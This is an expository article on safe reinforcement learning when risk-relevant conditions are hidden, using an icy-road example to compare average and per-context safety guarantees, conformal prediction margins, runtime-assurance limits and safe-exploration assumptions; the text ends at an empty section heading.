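# Safe learning when the conditions that determine risk are hidden

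## Safe learning and hidden contexts: the setting

Safe reinforcement learning studies systems that learn by trial and error while keeping harm below a limit. Which actions are harmful often depends on the surroundings. A speed that is safe on a dry road can be dangerous on a frozen one, and a robot arm can safely swing a light load faster than a heavy one. A *context* is a feature of the environment that the learner does not control and that changes which actions are safe. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) points out that earlier work on safe learning that considered contexts mostly assumed that the learner knew the current one. In practice, the learner may not know it. A context is *hidden* when the learner cannot measure it directly, though its observations may carry some information about it. For example, a temperature reading can make ice more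 or less likely without showing whether the road is icy.

### Rewards, costs and hidden parameters

In reinforcement learning, a learning system, called the agent, interacts with an environment step by step. In the loop that *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes, the agent keeps an internal state and feeds it to a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. If each observation reveals the full state of the environment, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). If the observations only partly reveal the state, it is a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

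Safety enters as a second quantity. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost to the reward and sets a ceiling on it. In the most common form, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, place first among seven, the learner solves

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{h}\,c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le \xi .$$

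Here $\pi$ is the policy, $V_r^\pi$ is its expected total reward, and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. The cost $c(s_h,a_h)$, between 0 and 1, is the harm done by action $a_h$ in state $s_h$ at step $h$ of a run of length $H$. The factor $\gamma_c$ gives later harm less weight, and $\xi$ is the limit. The model is popular largely because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and optimize the difference by standard methods.

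Nothing in this formula refers to a context. The model that supplies one is the hidden-parameter MDP, which Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, introduced for tasks that resemble one another without being identical, such as swinging bats of different lengths or handling cups with different amounts of liquid. The probability of the next state becomes

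$$T(s' \mid s,a,\theta),\qquad \theta\sim P_\Theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is a parameter that the agent never observes and $P_\Theta$ is the distribution it comes from. Each task has one value of $\theta$ from start to finish, and the agent knows when a new task begins. Formally this is a POMDP whose hidden state is $\theta$, but it is an easy one. For any given $\theta$ the task is an ordinary MDP, and because $\theta$ does not move, the agent has a stationary target to estimate.

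The same idea has several names. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) studies a setting where one of finitely many MDPs is chosen at random for each episode (a single run of the task), and lists hidden-model MDP, contextual MDP, multi-modal MDP and concurrent MDP among the earlier names. The abbreviation CMDP can mean constrained MDP, but in *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) it stands for *contextual* MDP, which need not have any safety limit.

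Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, put the two models together. Their constrained hidden-parameter MDP is the tuple $(S,A,\Theta,T,R,C,\gamma,P_\Theta)$, in this notation: states, actions, possible hidden parameters, transitions, reward, cost, discount factor and the prior over the parameters. They use it as the basis for a shield, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces those it judges unsafe. The learner maximizes expected reward averaged over $P_\Theta$, and the safety condition is a ceiling $d$ on the long-run cost per step:

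$$\lim_{H\to\infty}\frac{1}{H}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,T_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ \theta\Big]\le d .$$

The reward is an average over hidden parameters, but the $\theta$ after the bar means that the cost limit applies to each parameter separately. A low cost under common conditions therefore cannot make up for a high cost under rare ones. Many constraints in the field lack that $\theta$, so they allow this trade-off.

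### The icy road

A driver is on a road that is dry with probability 0.9 and icy with probability 0.1, and cannot tell which. Driving fast earns a reward of 10, but the driver crashes with probability 0 on a dry road and 0.4 on ice. Driving slowly earns 4 and never leads to a crash. An action is safe in a context if its crash probability there is at most 0.05. Driving fast is therefore safe on the dry road and unsafe on ice, while driving slowly is safe on both.

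The example involves two kinds of chance. Whether a fast car crashes on ice is ordinary noise, because once the road condition is known, past outcomes don't help predict the next one. The ice is a hidden context, which persists and changes the odds of everything that happens while it lasts. The difference shows in a comparison with a second road that is always in the same condition, where driving fast causes a crash 4% of the time. If every trip has one fast stretch and each trip's road condition is drawn independently, the two roads produce identical crash statistics. But if a trip has two fast stretches and the car survives a crash on the first, the chance of a second crash is still 4% on the uniform road and 40% on the road with hidden ice, where cars crash only on ice and the first crash therefore reveals it. A learner need only allow for ordinary noise in advance, but it can also use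 what it observes to infer a hidden context, if it survives long enough to do so.

How long a context lasts therefore matters. In a hidden-parameter MDP, it lasts for the whole episode, so the learner can accumulate evidence about it. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the context constant within an episode but lets it change between episodes in a pattern the learner can forecast. Its examples from driving include traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers.

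A context may also change partway through. Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMITE-RL*, model this with a hidden switch $d_t$ at every step. While $d_t=0$ the context $m$ stays put. When $d_t=1$ a new context arrives and the state restarts from a distribution that depends on it:

$$\begin{aligned}T(s',m'\mid s,a,m)={}&T_s(s'\mid s,a,m)\,\mathbb{1}\{m'=m\}\,P(d_t=0)\\&+\nu_0(s'\mid m')\,T_m(m'\mid m)\,P(d_t=1).\end{aligned}$$

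$T_s$ governs how the state changes within a context, $T_m$ governs the move from one context to the next, and $\nu_0$ gives the starting state under the new context. If the switch never fires, the context stays fixed for the episode. If it fires at every step, the model becomes a general POMDP. Most practical cases lie in between. Liang and colleagues give the examples of a viewer whose taste in films drifts and an industrial robot whose parts wear out unseen. The agent does not observe the switch, so it must infer both the present context and whether its older evidence still applies to that context. A driver leaving a frozen bridge, for example, must infer whether the road ahead is also frozen.

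### Why an average can hide the ice

Suppose the driver always drives fast. The crash rate over all trips is

$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times 0.4=0.04 .$$

Always driving fast leads to a crash in 4% of trips on average, which meets the average limit of 5%. It also earns 10 on every trip, the most any policy can earn. An algorithm that perfectly solves the constrained problem, with the limit placed on the average, will therefore return this policy, even though it crashes in 40% of trips on ice, eight times the limit. A better optimizer would not help, because the policy satisfies the constraint as written.

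In general, if a context occurs with probability $p$ and the average violation rate is limited to $\alpha$, the violation rate inside that context can be as high as $\alpha/p$ when all other contexts are harmless. With ice on 10% of trips, a 5% average limit allows a 50% crash rate on ice. With ice on 5% of trips or fewer, it allows a crash on every icy trip. An average limit therefore gives less protection in a dangerous context the rarer that context is. Staying within the limit also depends on the weather not changing. Always driving fast breaks the 5% limit once more than 12.5% of trips are icy, even though the policy and the danger of ice are the same as before.

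### What a safe learner can promise

The distinctions so far lead to four kinds of promise. In what follows, $p(c)$ is the probability of context $c$, and $v(c)$ is the probability of a violation in that context (here, a crash). The table applies each promise to the driver who always drives fast, with a tolerated rate $\alpha$ of 5%.

| Promise | Condition | Always driving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee | $\sum_c p(c)\,v(c)\le\alpha$ | Kept: 4% |
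| Per-context guarantee | $v(c)\le\alpha$ for every $c$ | Broken: 40% on ice |
| Every trial safe, with high probability | Pr(no unsafe trial in $T$ trials) $\ge 1-\delta$ | Broken for any $\delta$ below 88%: that is the chance of meeting ice within 20 trips |
| Long-run violation rate | violations in $T$ trials, divided by $T$, $\le\alpha$ | About 4% if crashes count, about 10% if unsafe choices count |

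The last row shows an easily missed ambiguity in this literature, where "violation" can mean either a bad outcome or an unsafe choice. A fast trip on ice that ends well by luck is a violation only in the second, stricter sense. The same behavior can therefore meet a limit on violations under one count and exceed it under the other.

The per-context guarantee implies the average one, because if the violation rate is at most 5% in every context, any weighted average of those rates is also at most 5%. A per-context guarantee therefore still holds in a harsh winter, provided that the winter brings more of the known contexts and no new ones. An average guarantee does not imply a per-context one, as the ice example shows, unless the average violation rate is exactly zero. In that case, the rate must be zero in every context that has a positive probability.

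A promise about every trial comes from work on trying out settings of a machine one by one. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, write the long-run promise as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big(q(x_t)<0\big)\le\alpha ,$$

where $x_t$ is the setting tried at step $t$ and a negative value of the constraint function $q$ means that the setting is unsafe. When the feedback is noisy, they ask that this inequality hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. SafeOpt, an established algorithm that tries only settings which its statistical model certifies, is then the special case $\alpha=0$. So a promise about every trial implies a promise about the long-run rate, with the same confidence. The converse does not hold. A 5% rate over 1,000 trips allows 50 unsafe ones, and all 50 may fall among the hundred or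 so icy trips. The confidence level can hide a context as well. If ice turned up in only one run in a hundred, a learner could do something unsafe in every such run and still keep a promise made with 99% confidence over all runs.

When the policy is fixed and contexts are drawn independently at constant frequencies, average and long-run promises coincide, because the long-run rate converges to the average by the law of large numbers. Otherwise the two promises differ, because the long-run rate describes the sequence of trials that actually occurred and requires no assumption about how often each context arises.

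Wachi and colleagues also prove that the chance of a run entering any unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of unsafe states in the run. Limiting the expected number to 0.05 therefore limits the chance of any unsafe visit to 5%. The converse fails here too, since a policy that goes wrong in one run out of 20, and then spends 100 steps in unsafe states, has an expected count of 5. They also show how to turn a budget for a whole run into a limit at each step. The agent subtracts each step's cost from the budget, and no step's cost may exceed what remains. In all these formulations, if the expectation or probability is taken over the hidden context as well, the guarantee holds only on average across contexts. The exceptions are constraints that must hold with probability one, which Wachi and colleagues observe usually reduce reward.

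Safe learning algorithms also differ in when their guarantees apply. Some guarantee safety during training, and others only once learning has converged. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists several of the best-known methods, including constrained policy optimization (CPO), without a theoretical guarantee at either stage. A guarantee that holds only after convergence does not protect a driver who is on ice while the algorithm is still learning. Baumann and Schön require safety in every experiment, including the first, with constraints $g_i(a,c)\ge 0$ that depend on both the policy's parameters $a$ and the unmeasured context $c$. At the first experiment the learner has no data from which to infer $c$, so they assume a *safe starting policy*, meaning at least one choice of $a$ that is safe in every context with high probability, even if its reward is poor. Their example is a mobile robot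 that barely moves. On the icy road, the safe starting policy is to drive slowly.

Each guarantee depends on assumptions. SafeOpt requires the constraint function to be smooth in a technical sense, with a known bound on how sharply it can vary. Zhang and colleagues object that such a bound is hard to set in practice. Their own method drops the smoothness assumption but accepts a violation rate above zero. I would not call either tradeoff better in general, because the choice depends on how serious a violation is, such as whether it wrecks the car or only scratches it.

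### Conformal prediction: margins from past errors

Several methods for hidden contexts rely on a tool from statistics, conformal prediction, which sets an error margin from past errors so that it covers the next error with a chosen probability. Suppose a model predicts a car's braking distance. The procedure that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call split conformal prediction works as follows. Fit the model on one part of the data. On the other part, with $m$ cases, record the absolute errors $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and sort them. The margin is

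$$\hat q=\text{the } k\text{-th smallest error},\qquad k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recorded errors and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 6 metres and the model predicts 30, the interval runs from 24 to 36 metres, and a cautious controller plans for 36. With only 10 recorded errors, $k$ would be 11. There is no eleventh error, so the margin is infinite: ten cases cannot support a 95% promise of this kind.

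The proof assumes that the new error is equally likely to take any rank among all $m+1$ errors. It is then among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(m+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. This holds regardless of the model's quality, but a bad model yields a wide margin.

The proof does assume *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Trips on the icy road also satisfy it if each trip's condition is drawn independently at the same odds, even when nobody records the ice. The 95% is then an average over dry and icy trips, so the margin can fail much more often on ice. Exchangeability fails if the recorded errors all come from one dry trip and the next comes from a new trip, because the old errors share a road condition that the new one may lack. It also fails when the weather drifts.

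The online version does without exchangeability by correcting itself. After each prediction it checks whether the truth fell outside the margin, sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if so and to 0 otherwise, and updates

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and a step size $\eta$ of one metre, each miss widens the margin by 95 centimetres and each success narrows it by 5. These changes balance when there is one miss for every 19 successes, which is the 5% target. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if errors never exceed $B$ and the starting margin lies between 0 and $B$, the miss rate after $T$ predictions is within $(B+\eta)/(\eta T)$ of $\alpha$. The bound holds because the margin stays within a limited range. Above $B$ a miss is impossible, so the margin shrinks, and below zero a miss is certain, so it grows. Past corrections add up to the margin's net change, so their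 sum is bounded too. With $B=20$ metres and 1,000 predictions, the miss rate lies between 2.9% and 7.1% for any sequence of roads.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, devised the original form of this method. They adjust the nominal error level instead of the margin itself:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which selects a higher quantile of the past errors and so widens the margin. They tested the rule on the daily volatility of share prices, with a 10% error target and $\gamma=0.005$. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. On these four, coverage over two-year windows stayed about as close to 90% as it would if errors were independent and occurred at a 10% rate. With the fixed level, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell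 during the 2008 financial crisis. The proven bound is much looser. With these settings it is $181/T$, so it guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 trading days, or about 70 years. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the same update to safety analysis with world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment will respond.

A method can have the correct long-run rate and still control it poorly at any given moment. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with independent draws from one distribution, a constant step size makes the chance of covering the next outcome keep swinging arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1. Shrinking the steps at a suitable rate prevents this if the prediction model stabilizes, but it also makes the method slower to respond to a change in the road.

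A margin covers prediction errors, but a learner still needs a way to use it to choose safe actions. Zhang and colleagues do this by tying the online update to the choice of trials. Each unsafe trial makes their algorithm more pessimistic about untried settings. When violations exceed the target by too much, the pessimism becomes infinite and the algorithm may choose only from an initial set of settings known to be safe. Their proof that the violation rate stays below $\alpha$ depends on this fallback, because trials from the initial set add no violations. On the icy road, the fallback is to drive slowly, which is safe on both ice and dry road. The guarantee would not hold if the fallback had been tested only on dry road, because it might be unsafe on ice.

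## What no method can guarantee

A driver who cannot see ice can still test for it by braking lightly and feeling whether the tires hold. The more clearly the test separates ice from dry road, the fewer mistakes the driver has to make. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) expresses this relationship as an exact limit. The paper studies a gate that checks each action a controller proposes and allows only those it can certify, much as a shield does. The limit applies to any rule that decides whether to act.

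### The theorem and its proof

Take an action that is safe in one context and unsafe in another, such as driving fast. The theorem relates three numbers:

- the *false admission rate* $\alpha$, the probability of allowing the action where it is unsafe (going fast on ice);
- the *false refusal rate* $\beta$, the probability of refusing it where it is safe (going slowly on dry road);
- the *total variation distance* $\delta$ between what the driver observes in the two contexts. This is the largest difference in probability that the contexts give to any one event, from 0 if the observations have identical distributions to 1 if they never overlap.

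Whatever the rule,

$$\alpha+\beta+\delta\ \ge\ 1 .$$

The proof is short. The decision depends only on what the driver observes and perhaps on a coin toss, so "the driver goes fast" is an event like any other. On dry road its probability is $1-\beta$, and on ice it is $\alpha$. No event's probability can differ by more than $\delta$ between the two contexts, and a coin toss cannot widen the gap because its odds are the same in both. Hence

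$$(1-\beta)-\alpha\ \le\ \delta ,$$

and moving the terms around gives the theorem.

The same limit applies however the driver reaches the decision, so a larger neural network using the same sensor faces the same limit as a simple threshold. A new sensor or a local weather report can increase the distance, because the distance covers all the information available for the decision. A designer can also use the inequality to calculate the distance needed for a target error rate. Error rates of 5% in both directions require a distance of at least 0.90, and rates of 1% require at least 0.98.

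Each error rate refers to one context, so the formula does not depend on how often ice occurs. The theorem therefore restricts guarantees for each context, but not guarantees averaged over contexts. For example, always driving fast has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which satisfies the inequality without any test, and it still keeps crashes to 4% of all trips.

### The brake test

Suppose a light brake test reads "grip" with probability 0.95 on dry road and 0.20 on ice, and that the test is harmless on both. With only two readings, the distance is the difference between those probabilities, 0.75. If the driver goes fast when the test reads "grip" and slowly otherwise, the false admission rate is 0.20 and the false refusal rate is 0.05. The distance and the two error rates add up to 1, so no other rule based on this test can lower one error rate without raising the other.

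A second test helps if, for a given road condition, its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If the driver requires a "grip" result from both tests, the false admission rate falls to $0.20^2=0.04$ and the false refusal rate rises to $1-0.95^2=0.0975$. The distance between the contexts is now $0.9025-0.04=0.8625$, and the two error rates and this distance again sum to exactly 1. Without independence, the gain can vanish. For example, if a dirty sensor makes the second reading a copy of the first, the distance stays at 0.75.

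The table compares several rules. Its last column multiplies the false admission rate by 0.4, the chance that a fast car crashes on ice.

| The driver goes fast after | False admission | False refusal | Distance | Sum | Crashes on icy trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grip" in a single test | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 8.0% |
| The same, but on a random 62.5% of "grip" readings | 0.125 | 0.406 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 5.0% |
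| "Grip" in both of two tests | 0.04 | 0.0975 | 0.8625 | 1.00 | 1.6% |
| "Grip" in at least one of two | 0.36 | 0.0025 | 0.8625 | 1.23 | 14.4% |
| "Grip" in at least two of three | 0.104 | 0.00725 | 0.88875 | 1.00 | 4.2% |
| "Grip" in all of three | 0.008 | 0.143 | 0.88875 | 1.04 | 0.3% |

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result covered in the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), explains why some rules meet the bound exactly and others miss it. The sum of the two error rates is smallest, at $1-\delta$, when the driver goes fast after exactly those readings that are more probable on dry road than on ice. One "grip" in two tests is more probable on ice (0.32 against 0.095), so a rule that accepts it misses the bound. Two in three is more probable on dry road (0.135 against 0.096), so the majority rule is right to accept it and meets the bound.

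A rule with the smallest sum can still be unsuitable for the driver. Suppose crashes must stay at or below 5% of icy trips, and the single test gives 8%. The best fix with one test is to ignore some "grip" readings at random, which makes the driver go slowly on 41% of dry trips. The inequality alone would have allowed 12.5%, so satisfying it does not prove that a suitable rule exists. With three tests, the majority rule meets the 5% limit, and the driver goes slowly on fewer than 1% of dry trips.

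### What repetition can and cannot add

Wan and colleagues work out how fast repetition can help in a standard case, where each reading is a linear function of the hidden condition plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Let $d$ be the gap between the average readings in the two contexts, in standard deviations of the noise, for the most revealing test available. After $T$ tests,

$$\delta_T\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{T}}{2}\,d .$$

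The derivation uses a second measure of the difference between distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up across tests. Each test contributes at most $d^2/2$, so $T$ tests contribute at most $Td^2/2$. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, which is $\sqrt{T}\,d/2$. The limit still holds if each test is chosen based on earlier results, because the bound of $d^2/2$ per test already covers the most revealing test.

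A weak signal requires many tests, because the distance grows at most with the square root of their number. Suppose a very gentle brake test shifts the average reading by a tenth of a standard deviation. Keeping the error rates in both directions at 5% requires a distance of 0.90, so the driver needs at least $(2\times0.90/0.1)^2=324$ tests. The inequality is loose at large distances, and an exact calculation for identical, independent tests gives 1,083. Halving the shift quadruples the number of tests, and the road has to stay in the same condition throughout.

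If the gap is zero for every available test, the distance is zero after any number of them, and the error rates satisfy $\alpha+\beta\ge1$. For example, a weighbridge measures a truck's total weight but not how high the load sits, which affects how fast the truck can safely take a bend. Even a thousand weighings therefore can't help decide whether to allow a higher speed if the uncertainty is about the load's height. Always refusing the higher speed gives error rates of 0 and 1, always allowing it gives 1 and 0, and tossing a fair coin gives one half each. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that control theorists knew this all-or-nothing version decades ago. They add a quantitative limit for tests that give partial information.

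Safe and unsafe contexts often produce nearly the same readings, because many contexts vary by degrees. Suppose fast driving requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.30. This coefficient is the greatest sideways or braking force the tires can transmit, divided by the load on them. Roads at 0.299 and 0.301 produce almost the same readings, but fast driving is safe only on the second. Near the threshold, no rule can both rarely allow fast driving on unsafe roads and rarely refuse it on safe ones. A safety margin keeps the first error rare by accepting more refusals on safe roads near the threshold.

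### Ways out

The theorem shows that no method can reliably distinguish, at runtime, two contexts that look alike. Safe operation is still possible, and Wan and colleagues list three ways to stay safe without distinguishing them.

The designer can rule out the dangerous context in advance. If heating keeps a road above freezing, or the road's operator closes it whenever frost is possible, the car never encounters ice and the theorem does not apply. The safety case then depends on the heating or the closure, and the remaining risk is that that measure fails.

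A driver can also keep to actions that are safe in both contexts, such as driving slowly or at any moderate speed at which the tires hold even on ice. The driver then never has to find out whether the road is icy, but gives up some speed on dry days. How much depends on how far the safe actions in the two contexts overlap.

When no proposed action is safe on both ice and dry road, the gate can hand control to a certified fallback, a recovery mode that engineers have checked separately, such as slowing to a stop at the roadside. The fallback must be certified for both conditions. It must also be available when needed, so Wan and colleagues count an action as admissible only if it leaves the fallback usable. A car already going too fast to stop on ice can no longer rely on stopping at the roadside.

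A designer could also accept a stated risk, but Wan and colleagues' worst-case terms rule out trading even a little danger for usefulness. Under the majority rule with three brake tests, which makes this trade, the driver wrongly goes fast on 10.4% of icy trips and crashes on 4.2% of all icy trips.

### When the safe actions teach nothing

The brake test was assumed to be harmless, but in practice the tests that reveal most about a road tend to be dangerous. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) notes that friction can generally be observed only at the limits of tire grip. Engineers have tried to infer it from slight tire slip during gentle driving, but the estimates are noisy, and the relation between slip and friction does not hold on every surface.

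Ojala's simulations suggest that gentle driving reveals little about friction. Four estimators that updated throughout the drive had average errors of 0.26 to 0.29 in the friction coefficient, which they could estimate as anything from 0.1 to 1. When Ojala made them ignore moments at which the slip was too small to distinguish from noise, the errors fell to between 0.10 and 0.14. The simulated car accelerated, braked and steered hard on purpose to provide enough informative moments, and Ojala expects worse results from ordinary driving.

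A learner that must stay safe can use only part of the information its environment offers. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) analyzes how this can stop learning. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner chooses an action $a$, suffers a loss, and receives a noisy measurement of a constraint $f^\star(a)$. The action is safe if $f^\star(a)\le0$. The learner does not know $f^\star$, but it knows a family of candidate functions that includes $f^\star$, and it starts with some actions that are safe under every candidate. A natural strategy is to discard the candidates that the measurements contradict and play only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. As the learner discards candidates, more actions become available.

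The strategy can stall in the first round. Suppose the constraint is $f\cdot a\le0$, where $f$ is an unknown vector of length at most 1, and the only action known to be safe is $a=0$. Every candidate $f$ gives $f\cdot0=0$, so measurements there contain only noise. The learner can't rule out any candidate, so no new action becomes available. The starting set causes the stall, since the family is easy to learn if the learner may try any action.

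Sridharan and Yoo generalize the example. Let $P^\star$ be a set of actions with these properties:

- every action in $P^\star$ is safe;
- even exact knowledge of the constraint on all of $P^\star$ leaves, for each action outside it, some candidate under which that action is unsafe;
- every action in $P^\star$ has a loss at least $c^\star$ higher than that of the best safe action.

Then any learner that guarantees safety in every round, with high probability, falls behind the best safe action by at least $c^\star T$ in total. Suppose the learner starts with all of $P^\star$ as its starting set, which can only help. Even with unlimited measurements there, it learns at most the exact value of the constraint on $P^\star$. By the second property, every action outside $P^\star$ could still be unsafe. To keep its guarantee, the learner must therefore stay in $P^\star$, where it loses at least $c^\star$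 in every round.

The icy road without a brake test is a case of this kind. Driving slowly never leads to a crash on either surface, so a driver who learns only from crashes observes the same thing on ice as on dry road. After a thousand slow trips on a dry road, the driver knows no more than at the start and has given up 6 units of reward on each trip. The distance in the first theorem is zero, but here the driver's own caution makes it zero, since a fast trip would have given information about the surface.

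Sridharan and Yoo's impossibility result applies to learners that must never exceed the limit, even once. The obstacle disappears if only the total violation over the whole run is limited. The learner may then play any action that is safe according to at least one remaining candidate. Sridharan and Yoo prove that, for families that are not too complex, the total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This is because an action can exceed the limit only by as much as the remaining candidates' predictions for it differ, and trying the action reduces that difference.

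### Assumptions that remove the obstacle

Without a safe starting policy, even the learner's first action is a gamble. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot tell which is which in advance, so no learner can guarantee a good outcome. The safe starting policy that Baumann and Schön assume removes the need to gamble, but as the slow driver example shows, it does not by itself let the learner improve.

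Safe learning requires some of the starting actions to be informative. With finitely many actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two candidate constraints differ by a minimum amount on at least one starting action. The learner plays the safe action on which the candidates disagree most until only one candidate is left. For linear constraints of the form $f\cdot a\le b$, with $b$ above zero, they assume that all actions up to size $b$ are safe. A robot arm with an unknown load could make small movements in every direction, learn how the load responds, and then scale up. Under this assumption, the average gap between the learner's loss and that of the best safe action tends to zero. If $b$ shrinks toward zero, the starting set shrinks toward the single uninformative action, and the proven bound on the gap grows without limit.

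The other common assumption is smoothness, which lets a method infer the safety of untried actions from tried ones. Suppose a car has 10 units of spare grip at 50 km/h, and spare grip can fall by at most one unit for each extra km/h. Speeds up to 60 are then safe without being tried. If a trial at 60 shows 4 units left, the known safe range extends to 64. This range stops growing where spare grip runs out, so the method cannot reach safe settings that lie beyond an unsafe range. The inference also holds for only one road condition at a time, since spare grip measured on a dry road doesn't show which speeds are safe on ice.

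Smoothness also gives weaker guarantees farther from familiar inputs. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. Abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have earned. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from the familiar inputs. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$, the number of rounds. Good performance on familiar inputs is then consistent with committing earning 1 every time or $1-LT$ every time. If the two are equally likely, the average shortfall from the best choices is at least $(LT-1)/2$ if the learner commits even once, and $T/2$ if it never commits. Either way, the shortfall grows linearly with $T$. When inputs come from one fixed distribution, however, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm brings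 the average shortfall to zero by committing only near familiar inputs and stopping wherever the evidence shows harm.

The weak point of assuming smoothness is the number used to express it. Like Zhang and colleagues, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) objects to the bound that SafeOpt needs, arguing that engineers cannot at present derive it from realistic prior knowledge. A bound that is too low easily leads to safety violations, and one that is too high can leave the algorithm with nothing new it may try. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and instead uses a limit on the function's slope, like the one in the grip example. But slope limits are about as hard to estimate, according to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), which estimates SafeOpt's bound from data and proves safety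 for the resulting algorithm. Any such method still needs some assumption, because every finite set of measurements is consistent with a function that drops sharply between the measured points.

Other work relies on a safe policy that stays below the risk limit by a known margin. If no single violation can exceed a known size, the learner can explore some of the time and still keep its average risk within the limit. Suppose the limit is a 5% crash rate and driving slowly causes no crashes. A driver who knows that fast driving causes a crash on at most 40% of trips on any road can drive fast on a random eighth of trips, since $0.125\times0.4=0.05$. This keeps the crash rate within the limit on every road, but it does not guarantee that every trip is safe.

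A learner can also ask for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent which asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations, and applies the answers to similar ones, can approach the mentor's average performance while asking ever more rarely, even if some mistakes are permanent. The guarantee improves slowly when a situation takes many dimensions to describe. With $n$ dimensions, their bound on the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so for $n=10$, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. If the context is hidden, the mentor must also know something about it that the learner does not. For example, a road worker who has just walked on the surface can help a driver tell ice from dry road, but a passenger who sees only the same brake readings as the driver has no information to add.

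## Measuring whether the sensors reveal the danger

The total variation distance between ice and dry road is easy to calculate for a brake test with two readings. For a robot that sees through a camera, nobody can write down how probable each image is in safe and unsafe situations, so engineers have to estimate from data how much the images reveal. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) did this in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* for a robot arm that had to keep a pan of wax from overheating in one task and avoid spilling rice from a bottle in another. In each task, they compared a system that had only a color camera with one that also had a sensor better suited to the danger.

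### Two ways to miss a danger

Both tasks used world models made up of an encoder, which compresses camera images and other readings into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a dynamics model, which predicts how an action will change that state. A *latent safety filter* is a shield that works on the latent state. A classifier rates each state as safe or unsafe, and the filter replaces any action that the dynamics model predicts will lead to an unsafe state. Such filters suit dangers that are hard to express as a formula. For example, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) used them to keep a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. However, a filter can react only to information that is in the latent state.

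Kim and colleagues identify two ways sensors can fail to reveal danger. In an *estimation gap*, the observations do not show whether the system is violating the limit now. Wax just below its temperature limit and wax just above it can look the same to a color camera. In a *prediction gap*, a failure is visible once it happens, but earlier observations do not show that it is coming. A camera can show spilled rice, but not whether an opaque bottle is full and would spill if the robot tilted it. The icy road also has a prediction gap, since a driver notices a skid at once but cannot see the ice that will cause it.

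An estimation gap can cause a filter to learn unsafe behavior. Kim and colleagues simulated a vehicle that heats up on a hot plate and has to leave before it burns. In the color images, the burn appears only after the vehicle has left the plate. The filter trained on these images kept the vehicle on the plate, where it burned without the images showing it. A filter that also had infrared images, which show heat directly, drove the vehicle off in time.

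Forecasts can also fail because the model has learned the system's motion poorly. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three families of world model on simple simulated systems, such as a pole hinged to a cart. When the models worked from images, their forecasts for the pole diverged from its actual motion within 0.6 seconds. Velocities were harder to recover from the latent states than positions, especially in models trained on images. Yet two of the three families could earn high rewards with inaccurate forecasts, so success at a task is weak evidence that a model can predict danger.

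### Why a missing variable is worse than an uncertain one

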